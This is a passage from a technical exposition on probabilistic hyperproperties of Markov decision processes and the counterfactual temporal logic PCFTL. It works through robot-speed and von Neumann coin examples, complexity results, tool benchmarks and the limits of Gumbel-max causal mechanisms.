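Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah use this idea in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their logic, PHL, adds probabilities and quantifiers over policies to HyperCTL*, a logic that relates paths to one another. Model checking is undecidable for PHL too, so they give two partial methods. The first lets a combined policy control all copies. Such a policy can do everything that separate policies can, so a guarantee that holds for all combined policies also holds for all separate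 ones, but a violation may be spurious. The second searches for separate policies and evaluates them with a model checker for Markov chains.

Both logics become decidable if policies must be memoryless and deterministic. HyperPCTL model checking with a single quantifier over policies is then NP-complete for ∃ and coNP-complete for ∀ in the number of states.

### Comparing sums of probabilities

Many practical requirements do not need the full logic. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, study *relational properties*, which compare weighted sums of probabilities. The basic form is

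∃σ₁ … σₙ. q₁ × Pr(F T₁) + … + qₘ × Pr(F Tₘ) ⋈ q.

Each probability has its own starting state and refers to one of the policies. The weights q₁ to qₘ may be negative, and ⋈ can stand for "at least", "more than", "within ε of" or "more than ε away from". A statement about all policies is the negation of a statement of this form. An event can also be visiting T infinitely often (G F T), and a specification can join several comparisons with "and".

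Such properties do not require self-composition, because once the policies are fixed, one can compute each probability on the original MDP. Gerlach and colleagues find the policies by turning the weighted sum into an expected reward.

Suppose the robot serves one customer across the dry floor from the previous section and another across the wet floor, and it can see which floor it is on. How much can the probability of success differ between the two customers under the same policy?

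1. Treat the two starting states separately. A policy with memory can remember where it started, so its choices for one start do not restrict its choices for the other.
2. Give a reward of 1 for success from the dry start and −1 for success from the wet start. If several targets matter from the same start, the state also records which ones the robot has visited, so that each counts only once.
3. Compute the minimum and maximum expected reward from each start. They are 0.9 and 0.9615 on the dry floor, and −0.97 and −0.862 on the wet floor.
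4. Add them up. The difference between the two probabilities lies between −0.07 and 0.0995.

So the two customers' chances differ by less than 0.1 under every policy. They can also be exactly equal, because 0 lies between the minimum and maximum differences, and a coin toss at the start between the minimising and maximising policies can give any difference in between. Here the minimising policy is always fast and the maximising policy is always slow. The mixture of them from the previous section gives both customers a chance of 0.925.

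This treats the two customers equally, but both are worse off than they need to be, since a robot that goes slow on the dry floor and fast on the wet one achieves 0.9615 and 0.97. A designer who wants both equality and decent service has to add a second comparison, such as "at least 0.95".

If each probability in a comparison has its own policy, computing each one's maximum and minimum separately is enough. For example, replacing the original robot's controller with another cannot change the probability of success by more than 0.07, because the maximum and minimum are 0.0615 apart.

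### Von Neumann's trick with unreliable coins

John von Neumann found a way to get a fair random bit from a biased coin. His method draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If each bit is 0 with probability p, the sequences 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is exactly fair.

Gerlach and colleagues let the bias vary from bit to bit between 0.59 and 0.61. They model this as an MDP whose policy picks the bias of each bit. A policy that randomises between 0.59 and 0.61 can produce any bias in between. They require that the probabilities of returning 0 and returning 1 differ by at most ε under every policy.

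With a reward of 1 for returning 0 and −1 for returning 1, the expected reward is the difference between the two probabilities. To make it as large as possible, the policy gives 0 a probability of 0.61 on the first bit and 0.59 on the second. If the first bit is 0, the procedure returns 0 with probability 0.41 and otherwise starts again. If the first bit is 1, it returns 1 with probability 0.59 and otherwise starts again. The maximum x therefore satisfies

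x = 0.61 × (0.41 + 0.59x) + 0.39 × (−0.59 + 0.41x) = 0.02 + 0.5198x,

which gives x ≈ 0.042. By choosing 0.59 first and 0.61 second, the policy gets the minimum, −0.042. The trick therefore fails exact fairness (ε = 0) but meets the requirement for ε = 0.1, as the tool of Gerlach and colleagues confirms. Using a single bit directly would give a difference of up to 0.22.

Comparing the extremes separately would have missed the unfairness, because the probabilities of returning 0 and 1 both range from 0.479 to 0.521. But when one is at its highest, the other is at its lowest.

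Drawing more bits makes the result less fair. A longer version draws 2N bits and returns the first if there are equally many zeros and ones. With 20 bits, a policy can already push the difference above 0.1, because it has more opportunities to steer the count. (Gerlach and colleagues' discussion has the 20-bit version passing at 0.1, but their table of results has it failing, which a calculation by hand confirms.)

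### Repeated visits

Gerlach and colleagues also check a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon in which processes arranged in a ring pass tokens to random neighbours. Tokens that meet at a process merge into one. The usual requirement is that eventually only one token remains, and the protocol meets it with probability 1. A faulty version in which one process never passes its token on also meets it with probability 1, although the remaining token then stays at that process forever.

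The relational requirement is that neighbouring processes have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often. In the correct protocol, this probability is 1 for every process. In the faulty protocol, it is 1 for the broken process and 0 for the others, so the check fails. An ordinary LTL check that each process holds a token infinitely often would also find this fault.

The algorithm reduces repeated visits to reachability. It collapses each maximal end component into a single state, much as interval iteration does, then adds final states that record which targets a policy can visit infinitely often in that component.

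### Simple policies make the problem harder

In the following table, T₁ and T₂ are sets of target states, and each question asks whether suitable policies exist:

| Question | Any policy | Memoryless deterministic policies only |
|---|---|---|
| Does one policy reach T₁ and T₂ with equal probability? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does one policy reach them with probabilities within ε > 0 of each other? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
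| Do two separate policies reach T₁ and T₂ with equal probability? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a pair of policies where the first reaches T₁ at least as often as the second reaches T₂? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Restricting the policies makes the full logic decidable but makes these simple comparisons harder. For the two customers, the four memoryless deterministic policies give differences of −0.070, −0.008, 0.038 and 0.099, none of which is 0. In a larger model, any of the exponentially many such policies might give exactly the right value. If a policy may toss a coin at the start, the minimum and maximum differences are enough to decide the comparison.

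Even with arbitrary policies, the running time can grow exponentially with the number of distinct target sets, because the state has to record which ones the system has visited. The general problem for reachability is PSPACE-hard. It takes polynomial time if the number of target sets is fixed, if the system can never leave a target state, or if every probability has its own policy. For repeated visits, the general problem is NP-complete. Policies need less memory here because one that visits every target repeatedly does not have to record which ones it has visited.

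Joining several comparisons with "and" keeps these three special cases polynomial, unless a comparison requires two values to differ by more than some positive ε. Such a comparison contains a hidden "or", since either value may be larger. The problem is then NP-complete even with only one target set that the system can never leave.

### Speed and the choice of policies

Gerlach and colleagues built their prototype on Storm and compared it with two tools for more general hyperproperties, HyperProb and HyperPAYNT. They ran all three on a laptop with a limit of one hour per problem. Some of the results:

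| Problem | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attack, one policy | 423 | Under 1 s | Under 1 s | 3,055 s |
| Timing attack, two policies | 13,039 | Under 1 s | 115 s | Not supported |
| Timing attack, two policies | 307,175 | 23 s | Over 1 hour | Not supported |
| Von Neumann's trick, 200 bits, ε = 0 | 39,803 | 11 s | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |
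| Faulty token ring, 22 processes | 2,097,152 | 2,082 s | Not supported | Out of memory |

Part of the speed-up comes from building the model faster. In the second row, the search took only about 2 of HyperPAYNT's 115 seconds. The prototype timed out on a password-checking model with about 986,000 states, and it does not yet handle several comparisons joined with "and".

The two older tools consider only memoryless deterministic policies, and this restriction can change the result. In one group of seven benchmarks, the property to check is that every policy reaches the target from one starting state at least as often as from another. The property fails in all seven when arbitrary policies are allowed, but holds in four of them when policies must be memoryless and deterministic. A policy that remembers where it started can violate the property by choosing worse actions after starting from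 the first state, even in states that both executions visit. Whether this is a real violation depends on whether the deployed system could remember its starting point.

### Learning policies for hyperproperties

These methods all need known transition probabilities. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses reinforcement learning when they are unknown. It takes requirements written in HyperLTL, which puts quantifiers over executions in front of an LTL formula. In the main example, a firefighter and a medic move on a 3 × 3 grid. The medic must not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire there, and the two must stay within two cells of each other. The formula has the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, meaning that for every path of the firefighter there is a path for the medic that meets both conditions.

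The method first replaces "there is a path" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's, a standard step in logic called *Skolemization*. It then scores each pair of paths by how clearly the pair satisfies or violates the formula. "And" and "always" take the lowest score of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. A standard learning algorithm uses these scores as rewards.

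The stated goal is to maximise the probability that the paths satisfy the formula, but a high expected score does not guarantee a high probability. Suppose one pair of policies scores 1 in 90 per cent of runs and −10 in the rest, averaging −0.1. Another pair scores 0.1 in half its runs and −0.1 in the other half, averaging 0. The learner would select the second pair, although it violates the formula in 50 per cent of runs rather than 10.

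The quantifier ∀τ₁ is also weaker here than in a model checker. Hsu and colleagues choose the firefighter's policy together with the medic's, so success is little evidence that the specification would hold if the firefighter behaved differently. As with any trained policy, a guarantee requires a separate check against a model with known probabilities, here on the self-composition of the induced chains.

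### Independent chance events

In a self-composition, each copy has its own independent chance events. Suppose one copy of the original robot goes fast and the other always goes slow. The probability that the fast copy crashes and the slow one arrives is 0.1 × 0.9615 ≈ 0.096. The slow copy arrives with probability 0.9615 whether or not the fast one crashes. To determine whether going slow would have prevented the crash, an investigator needs both executions to share the same chance events.

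## Interventions and counterfactuals in a temporal logic

Kazemi and Paoletti designed Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic (PCFTL), which can compare executions with the same chance events. They published it in 2022, revised it in 2023, and extended it with Jessica Lally in a 2025 journal version.

For a robot that starts with the always-fast policy, the logic separates three questions:

- How likely is the robot to succeed if it keeps its policy? The answer is 0.9.
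- How likely is it to succeed if it switches to always slow now? This is an *interventional* query, and the answer is 0.9615.
- The robot has just gone fast and crashed. How likely would it have been to succeed if it had switched to always slow one step earlier, with the same chance events? This is a *counterfactual* query, and PCFTL's answer is about 0.776.

The counterfactual answer is lower than 0.9615 because the crash is evidence of bad luck, and some of that bad luck would also have affected a slow robot.

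### The counterfactual operator

PCFTL replaces the probability operator of PCTL with

I@t.P⋈p [ ψ ].

Here I denotes an intervention and t is a number of steps. The formula means that if the intervention I had taken effect t steps before the end of the observed run and stayed in force, the probability of ψ would have satisfied the bound ⋈ p. An intervention could change any part of the model, but Kazemi and Paoletti consider only those that replace the policy. ∅ denotes no intervention.

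With t = 0 and no intervention, this is the ordinary operator for the current policy. With t = 0 and an intervention I, it is an interventional query, and with t above 0 it is a counterfactual. If I is the switch from always fast to always slow, and ψ is ¬crash U goal, the values are:

| Formula | Before the first attempt | After going fast and crashing |
|---|---|---|
| ∅@0.P=? [ ψ ] | 0.9 | 0 |
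| I@0.P=? [ ψ ] | 0.9615 | 0 |
| ∅@1.P=? [ ψ ] | No earlier step | 0 |
| I@1.P=? [ ψ ] | No earlier step | 0.776 |

Switching after the crash is too late, so I@0 gives 0. ∅@1 also gives 0, because the same policy with the same chance events repeats the same run. The logic evaluates ψ from the moment of the intervention. To evaluate ψ from the present instead, one writes F[t,t] ψ, which means "ψ holds after exactly t steps".

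The full grammar in the journal version is:

- State formulas: Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | I@t.P⋈p [ ψ ] | I@t.R≤k⋈r | Δ@t.P⋈p [ ψ ] | Δ@t.R≤k⋈r
- Path formulas: ψ ::= Φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | ψ U[a,b] ψ

The R operators bound the expected reward over k steps, and each Δ operator compares the effects of two interventions. The second part of the "until" must come true within the interval [a, b].

One of Kazemi and Paoletti's example formulas is a "regret monitor":

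∅@t.P<p [ ψ ] → I@t.P≥p [ ψ ].

The monitor states that if the actual policy failed to provide probability p, the alternative would have provided it. For the crashed robot, with t = 1 and p = 0.95, the actual policy failed to provide p, but the slow policy would have provided only 0.776. The monitor is therefore false, and the investigator can't claim that the slow policy would have met the requirement in the circumstances of this run.

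In the journal version, Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti prove that every PCTL* formula is also a PCFTL formula, but not the other way round. This comparison assumes a fixed policy, whereas on an MDP the P operator of PCTL ranges over all policies. PCFTL has no such quantifier, so showing that every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 still requires computing the minimum success probability over all policies.

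### Why a state and an MDP are not enough

A PCTL formula is true or false in a state, because the current state and the policy determine the probabilities of what happens next. Counterfactuals also depend on the past. Suppose two robots have crashed, one after going fast and the other after going slow. Both are now in the same state, but "it would have succeeded if it had gone slow" has probability 0.776 for the first robot and 0 for the second. PCFTL therefore evaluates formulas on an observed path.

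An MDP also contains too little information, because it does not link the outcomes of different actions under the same circumstances. A *structural causal model* (SCM) supplies this link. It has four parts:

- unobserved random inputs, called exogenous variables, which are independent of one another,
- the variables of interest, called endogenous,
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own random input,
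- a probability distribution over the random inputs.

No variable may be a direct or indirect cause of itself. Once the random inputs have definite values, the functions determine everything else.

The journal version opens with the example of a robot in the plane. Its next position is its current position plus the move it chooses plus a random push:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ + Uₜ.

The robot must stay out of the region where the first coordinate is at least 1 and the second at least 2. On its third move it chooses to stay at (0.8, 1.75), but ends up at (1.3, 2.1), inside the region. The push on that move must have been the difference between the two positions, (0.5, 0.35), and the same subtraction gives the pushes on the other two moves. One can then replay the run with the same pushes and different moves. If the robot goes up by 0.5 instead of 1 on its first move, and moves by (−0.4, −0.2) on its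 third instead of staying put, it ends up at (0.9, 1.4), outside the region.

The SCM for an MDP has the same form:

- S₁ = f₀(U₀) gives the first state.
- Aₜ = π(Sₜ) gives the action that the policy chooses.
- Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ) gives the next state.

Each time step has its own variables, so the SCM has no cycles even if the MDP does, for example, when a slow attempt leaves the robot in s0. Switching the policy replaces the second equation and leaves the others unchanged.

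### The Gumbel-max mechanism

The function f has to turn random noise into a next state with the right probabilities. Kazemi and Paoletti use a mechanism that Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019:

Sₜ₊₁ = the state s that maximises log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + G(s, t).

Each G(s, t) is an independent random number from the standard Gumbel distribution. One can generate it as −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. A standard result, the Gumbel-max trick, guarantees that each state wins with exactly the probability that the MDP gives it. (The 2022 text misplaces a bracket and puts the noise inside the logarithm, which the journal version corrects.)

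For example, the noise for the robot's first attempt might be −0.5 for the goal, 2.6 for the crash and 0.3 for s0:

| Next state | Noise G | Fast: log P + G | Slow: log P + G |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | −0.5 | −0.61 | −1.19 |
| crash | 2.6 | **0.30** | −1.31 |
| s0 | 0.3 | −∞ | **−0.43** |

With this noise, the robot crashes if it goes fast and stays in s0 if it goes slow. The two outcomes are comparable because the noise is the same for both actions.

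A simpler mechanism divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per state and draws a single uniform number. Its counterfactual answers depend on the order of the pieces, which is arbitrary. The Gumbel-max mechanism avoids this and has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means that an observed outcome i can change to j under an intervention only if the intervention multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i.

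Suppose a slow attempt ended in a crash. Going fast instead multiplies the probability of a crash by 5 and of reaching the goal by 1.8, and reduces the probability of staying in s0 to 0. The probability of a crash increases by the largest factor, so the robot would also have crashed at the fast speed. This conclusion is plausible for speeds, but it depends on the choice of mechanism, and other mechanisms would fit the same MDP.

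### Abduction, action and prediction

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. For the robot that went fast and crashed, they are:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise from the observed run. Many values of the noise lead to the same next state, so subtraction doesn't work here. Kazemi and Paoletti instead draw noise at random and discard every draw that does not reproduce the observation. A fast attempt crashes with probability 0.1, so about one draw in ten survives.
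2. **Action.** Replace the always-fast policy with the always-slow policy.
3. **Prediction.** Run the changed model with the surviving noise. The slow attempt crashes with probability 0.2, reaches the goal with probability 0.172 and leaves the robot in s0 with probability 0.628.

The value 0.2 follows from counterfactual stability. Any noise that makes a slow robot crash also makes a fast one crash, so the share of fast crashes that would also have happened at slow speed is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. The other two values come from integrating over the noise.

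If the slow robot is still in s0, its run continues past the end of the observed one. There is no evidence about the noise of these later steps, so the model draws fresh noise and the robot succeeds with its usual probability of 0.9615. In total, the probability of success is

0.172 + 0.628 × 0.9615 ≈ 0.776.

Kazemi and Paoletti stress that their counterfactuals continue into the future. Earlier work on counterfactuals in MDPs stopped at the end of the observed run, and by then the slow robot would have arrived with probability only 0.172. They give the example of two policies that both avoid an obstacle during the observed period, although one leaves the system in a more dangerous position.

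The journal version turns the result back into an MDP, the *counterfactual MDP*. Its states are pairs (s, i) of an original state and a position on the observed path. Transitions before the end of the path use the inferred noise, and later ones use the original probabilities. If the observed path consists of a single state, the counterfactual MDP is the original MDP.

On longer runs, the outcome can depend on when the intervention happens. Suppose an always-slow robot made one undecided attempt and then crashed. If it had switched to fast for the second attempt (t = 1), it would still have crashed, because of counterfactual stability. If it had gone fast from the start (t = 2), it would have succeeded with probability 0.869. Its undecided first attempt rules out the noise that would have made a slow robot crash on that attempt, but not all the noise that would have made a fast one crash.

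### Causal effects

A *causal effect* is the difference between the probabilities of ψ under two interventions. In PCFTL it has its own operator,

Δ@t.P⋈p [ ψ ], with the value I₁@t.P=? [ ψ ] − I₀@t.P=? [ ψ ].

Let I₁ be the switch from always fast to always slow, and let I₀ be no intervention. Before the first attempt, the effect of I₁ relative to I₀ on the probability of reaching the goal is 0.9615 − 0.9 = 0.0615. After a fast attempt that crashed, the effect of having gone slow instead is 0.776 − 0 = 0.776. After a fast attempt that reached the goal, the effect is 0.982 − 1 = −0.018, because a slow robot might have needed further attempts and crashed on one of them.

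Statisticians call the first number a conditional average treatment effect, since it averages over all runs from the current state. The other two are individual treatment effects, which apply to a particular observed run. The individual effects average 0.0615 when weighted by how often fast attempts crash and arrive. PCFTL cannot directly express an average effect over several possible initial states, because every formula refers to an observed path that starts in one of them. One has to compute the effect for each initial state and average the results.

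### Checking formulas by simulation

Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti show that PCFTL is decidable. If counterfactual operators occur inside path formulas, the model checker has to keep track of the last T states, where T depends on how far back the interventions go. They describe the running time as polynomial in the size of the induced Markov chain, which holds only for fixed T, because n states have nᵀ histories of length T. A model with 100 states and T = 10 has 10²⁰ such histories.

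In practice they use statistical model checking, which restricts them to time-bounded formulas without nested counterfactuals. The time bound matters little for the robot, since the probability that the outcome is still undecided after ten slow attempts in a row is below 0.001. They leave exact algorithms to future work.

To decide whether a probability is at least θ, they use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It simulates one run after another and compares two hypotheses, that the probability is θ + δ and that it is θ − δ. After m runs with d successes, the ratio of their likelihoods is

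(θ − δ)ᵈ (1 − θ + δ)ᵐ⁻ᵈ / ((θ + δ)ᵈ (1 − θ − δ)ᵐ⁻ᵈ).

The test accepts the formula if the ratio falls to β / (1 − α) or below, rejects it if the ratio rises to (1 − β) / α or above, and otherwise continues. α is the permitted chance of rejecting a true formula, and β is the permitted chance of accepting a false one. Neither limit applies if the true probability lies within δ of θ.

In the larger experiments, θ is 0.9, δ is 0.02, α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. With these values, 7 failures in a row are enough to reject, while acceptance takes at least 36 successes. A β of 0.2 is high for a safety check, because a policy with a success probability of 0.88 can pass up to one time in five.

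Simulating both policies with the same noise and averaging the difference gives an estimate of a causal effect. For the robot before its first attempt, this reduces the variance by about 29 per cent compared with simulating the policies separately. The reduction comes from runs in which the shared noise makes both policies succeed or both fail. It does not improve the worst-case guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires four times as many runs for a difference as for a single probability, because a difference can lie between −1 and 1 rather than between 0 and 1.

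### Grid worlds and neural policies

The first experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid on which an agent must reach a goal within 10 steps without entering an unsafe region. Chance overrides the agent's move with probability 0.1. The original policy is deliberately unsafe, and the intervention replaces it with an optimal one. Kazemi and Paoletti generated 100 runs of the original policy, drew 20 samples of the noise for each, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

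The optimal policy did clearly better in the counterfactual runs than the original policy did in the observed runs. Its advantage was smaller when the switch came one step later. In a third variant, the observed runs had length 2, so most of each evaluation concerned the future.

An ordinary model checker could have computed all these averages. Averaging the counterfactual probability over all runs of the original policy, weighted by their likelihood, gives the interventional probability, because the evidence from lucky and unlucky runs cancels out. For the robot, the counterfactual values of 0.982 after an arrival and 0.776 after a crash average to 0.9615. The same holds for a switch after one step, since that is a policy that changes over time.

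Kazemi and Paoletti use this equality as a sanity check. They simulate the new policy directly and find that the resulting distribution is indistinguishable from that of the averaged counterfactuals. This shows that the noise sampling works, but it does not support the choice of the Gumbel-max mechanism, because any mechanism that reproduces the MDP's transition probabilities would pass the same test.

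The second experiment uses four environments from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In each one, Kazemi and Paoletti trained two convolutional neural networks with the same standard algorithm, one for 10 million time steps and the other for only 200. The well-trained network was the original policy, and the intervention replaced it with the undertrained one, either at the start of a 50-step run or ten steps later. The requirement was success with probability at least 0.9. The table gives each verdict with the number of simulated runs it took:

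| Environment | Task | Well-trained | Undertrained from the start | Undertrained after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal | True (75) | False (25) | False (25) |
| DoorKey | Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | True (125) | False (25) | False (25) |
| GoToDoor | Reach the door of a given colour | True (125) | False (25) | False (25) |
| Fetch | Pick up an object and carry it to the goal | True (75) | False (25) | False (50) |

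They also tested whether the switch would have raised the probability of success, and after 50 to 100 runs the answer was no in all eight cases. They report the numbers of runs but not the running times.

The results show that the method works with neural networks and needs few simulations when the answer is clear. They are weak evidence that counterfactuals are useful, because a network trained for 200 steps would presumably also fail an ordinary check. A more informative test would determine, for each failure of a good policy, whether another good policy would have avoided it.

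### What the logic adds to ordinary checks

An interventional query about a known policy can be answered with an ordinary check of that policy, without any new logic. A nested query, such as "the robot reaches a state from which switching to fast would succeed with probability at least 0.9", takes two ordinary checks. The first finds and labels those states, and the second computes the probability of reaching one of them.

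PCFTL still makes such questions easier to write down and avoids mistakes about which policy applies where. But its main advantage is that it can also express counterfactual questions, which no check of the slow policy can answer.

Kazemi and Paoletti give rare runs as one example of where counterfactuals are useful. If an accident required an unusual series of events, simulating the new policy will hardly ever reproduce them, so it shows little about how that policy would have performed. Abduction avoids this by fixing those events before the simulation. Each time step has its own noise, which can be inferred separately, so a long observed run doesn't make the sampling impractical.

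### What the answers assume

The method requires finite sets of states and actions, and exact transition probabilities. An error in these probabilities can change the result of a counterfactual without changing the result of an ordinary check. The value of 0.9615 for always slow does not depend on how often a fast robot crashes, but the counterfactual does. If fast attempts crashed with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the chance that a slow robot would have crashed at once on the observed run would be 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 instead of 0.2.

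Policies must be deterministic. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti say that this loses no generality. That is true when searching for the best policy for reaching a goal, but many trained networks choose their actions at random. To model the robot that picks fast on 20 per cent of its visits, the SCM would need another random input for the choice of speed, and the analyst would have to decide whether a replay keeps that input too.

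The random inputs must also be independent, so there can be no hidden common causes. Suppose the robot crashed because of oil on the floor. In the SCM, a slow robot that survives its first attempt gets fresh noise for the second and then succeeds with probability 0.9615. But the oil would still be there, so 0.776 is probably too high. Including the oil in the state would fix this, but only if the modeller knows about it.

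A hidden cause can also distort the transition probabilities. If an operator chose the fast speed only when the floor looked dry, the recorded crash rate for fast attempts would be too low for a robot that always goes fast, and an ordinary check of the fast policy would have the same error.

### Related logics and later work

*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) also combines temporal and counterfactual operators, and Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti call it the closest work to theirs. Its logic builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the most similar worlds where its condition is true. The worlds here are infinite sequences of states, such as a counterexample from a model checker. Alternatives are found by changing the observed sequence directly, without a model of the system that produced it.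 The logic can therefore be applied to a recorded trace from an unknown system, but it has no probabilities, so it cannot express how likely an alternative would have been.

PCFTL evaluates an alternative policy that the user supplies, while other methods search for alternatives. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a method by Kobialka and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to a policy that makes it reach desirable states with high probability, and another by Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez that looks for alternative paths that differ from the observed one in at most k actions. For the crashed robot, such a search would return "go slow on the first attempt" without anyone suggesting it.

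Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti have since worked on the assumptions behind counterfactual answers. The journal version of PCFTL still uses only the Gumbel-max mechanism, on the grounds that the alternatives are too slow or need extra assumptions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) uses software for interval MDPs and derives explicit bounds on counterfactual transition probabilities that allow for both uncertain dynamics and an unknown causal mechanism. Lally and colleagues also search for policies that guarantee a desired expected reward under every counterfactual model within these bounds, while changing as few of the original actions as possible in the worst case.

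## Why the model does not determine its counterfactuals

The value of 0.776 for the crashed robot depends on the Gumbel-max mechanism, which the MDP does not specify. A simpler question is whether the robot, which went fast and crashed, would also have crashed at once if it had gone slow. In a new run, going slow leads to an immediate crash with probability 0.02, but for the run that happened, the MDP is compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.2.

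### One unknown number

An SCM fixes what happens at both speeds for each value of the random input. It therefore gives a probability to every pair of outcomes, such as "crash if fast, goal if slow". The MDP gives only the totals for each speed. If j is the probability of noise that makes the robot crash at both speeds, the other entries follow:

| | Slow: crash | Slow: no crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
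| Fast: crash | j | 0.1 − j | 0.1 |
| Fast: no crash | 0.02 − j | 0.88 + j | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so j lies between 0 and 0.02. Given that a fast attempt crashed, a slow one would have crashed with probability j / 0.1, which lies between 0 and 0.2. In general, if the observed outcome had probability p and the outcome in question has probability q under the other action, the counterfactual probability lies between

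max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

No experiment can measure j, because each attempt happens at only one speed. Ten million attempts at each speed would estimate the probabilities 0.1 and 0.02 very accurately but would not narrow the range of j that they allow.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) describes an SCM as a *coupling*, a joint distribution with prescribed totals. We can easily build several couplings for the robot, either by drawing a separate random number for each speed or by using one number for both and dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the next states in some order. The table shows what would have happened to the crashed robot under each coupling. The last column assumes that the robot keeps going slow after the first attempt, with fresh randomness.

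| Mechanism | Crash at once | Goal at once | Still in s0 | Success in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9615 |
| One number, order goal, crash, s0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9615 |
| One number, order crash, s0, goal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.769 |
| One number, order crash, goal, s0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One number, crash first if fast, goal first if slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
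| Gumbel-max | 0.2 | 0.172 | 0.628 | 0.776 |

All six reproduce the MDP exactly.

### Gumbel-max as a race

The Gumbel-max row follows from rewriting the mechanism. A standard Gumbel number is G = −log E, where E = −log u is an exponential random variable with rate 1. So

log P + G = −log(E / P),

and the state with the largest log P + G is the one with the smallest E / P. One can picture a race in which each state s arrives at time E(s) / P(s) and the first arrival becomes the next state. Changing the speed changes the probabilities P but keeps the same E.

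The robot crashes at both speeds if the crash state wins both races. At the fast speed, this requires E(goal) > 9 E(crash), because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At the slow speed, it requires E(goal) > 25 E(crash) and E(s0) > 24 E(crash), and the requirement for the fast speed then holds automatically. For independent exponential variables, the probability that one exceeds a times a third variable and another exceeds b times that same variable is 1 / (1 + a + b). Hence

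j = 1 / (1 + 25 + 24) = 0.02.

This is the largest possible value of j, and it gives the counterfactual probability 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

For a slow robot to reach the goal at once on the noise of a fast crash, E(goal) must be between 9 and 25 times E(crash), and E(s0) must be greater than 0.96 E(goal). The same kind of integral gives a probability of 0.0172 that both conditions hold. Dividing by 0.1, the probability of a fast crash, gives a conditional probability of 0.172. The remaining 0.628 is the conditional probability that the slow robot's next state is s0.

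### From the first step to the whole task

The slow robot succeeds if it reaches the goal at once, and if it stays in s0, it succeeds later with probability 0.9615. The worst SCM turns as many fast crashes as possible into slow crashes and the rest into undecided attempts, which gives 0.8 × 0.9615 ≈ 0.769. The best SCM turns every fast crash into a slow arrival, which gives 1. The Gumbel-max value of 0.776 is close to the bottom of this range, while the interventional value of 0.9615 is well inside it.

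For a fast robot that arrived instead of crashing, the range is only 0.957 to 0.983. In every SCM, the counterfactual values after a crash and after an arrival must average 0.9615, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, so the range after a crash is nine times as wide. SCMs can therefore disagree most about the counterfactuals of rare outcomes, which usually include accidents.

The model constrains the answer to the reverse question even less. If the robot went slow and crashed, a fast attempt would have crashed with probability j / 0.02, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

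### What an accident investigator may conclude

Legal questions often have this form. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) mentions medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach of the standard of care. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) uses the hypothetical case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive with the scans. An average over all patients would ignore how her disease developed. For example, if she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, and scans would have been less likely to save her.

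For the robot, the investigator can say that going slow would have avoided the immediate crash with probability at least 0.8 and would have led to the goal with probability at least 0.769. These bounds hold for every causal mechanism compatible with the MDP, and they meet a "more likely than not" standard of proof.

The investigator cannot say whether a slow robot would have met the 0.95 requirement in the circumstances of this run, because the regret monitor from the previous section is false for p = 0.95 with Gumbel-max but true with a separate random number for each speed. A report that gives only the figure 0.776 omits this disagreement.

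Evidence about the mechanism can narrow the range. If the robot's log records that a wheel locked, and engineers know that a locked wheel causes a crash at either speed, then a slow attempt would have crashed too. More crash statistics for each speed cannot replace such evidence.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel-max because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an intervention can change the observed outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

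The main argument for stability is that an outcome should change only if there is a reason for it to change. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes in which an intervention leaves the probability of outcome 2 at 0.25 and lowers that of outcome 3 from 0.3 to 0.25. If one random number selects the outcome and the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, an observed outcome 2 would have become outcome 3 under the intervention, a change that stability rules out. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have become outcome 4, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

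With only two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, an older condition that epidemiologists use. Under monotonicity, a treatment that raises the average chance of survival never kills a patient who would have survived without it.

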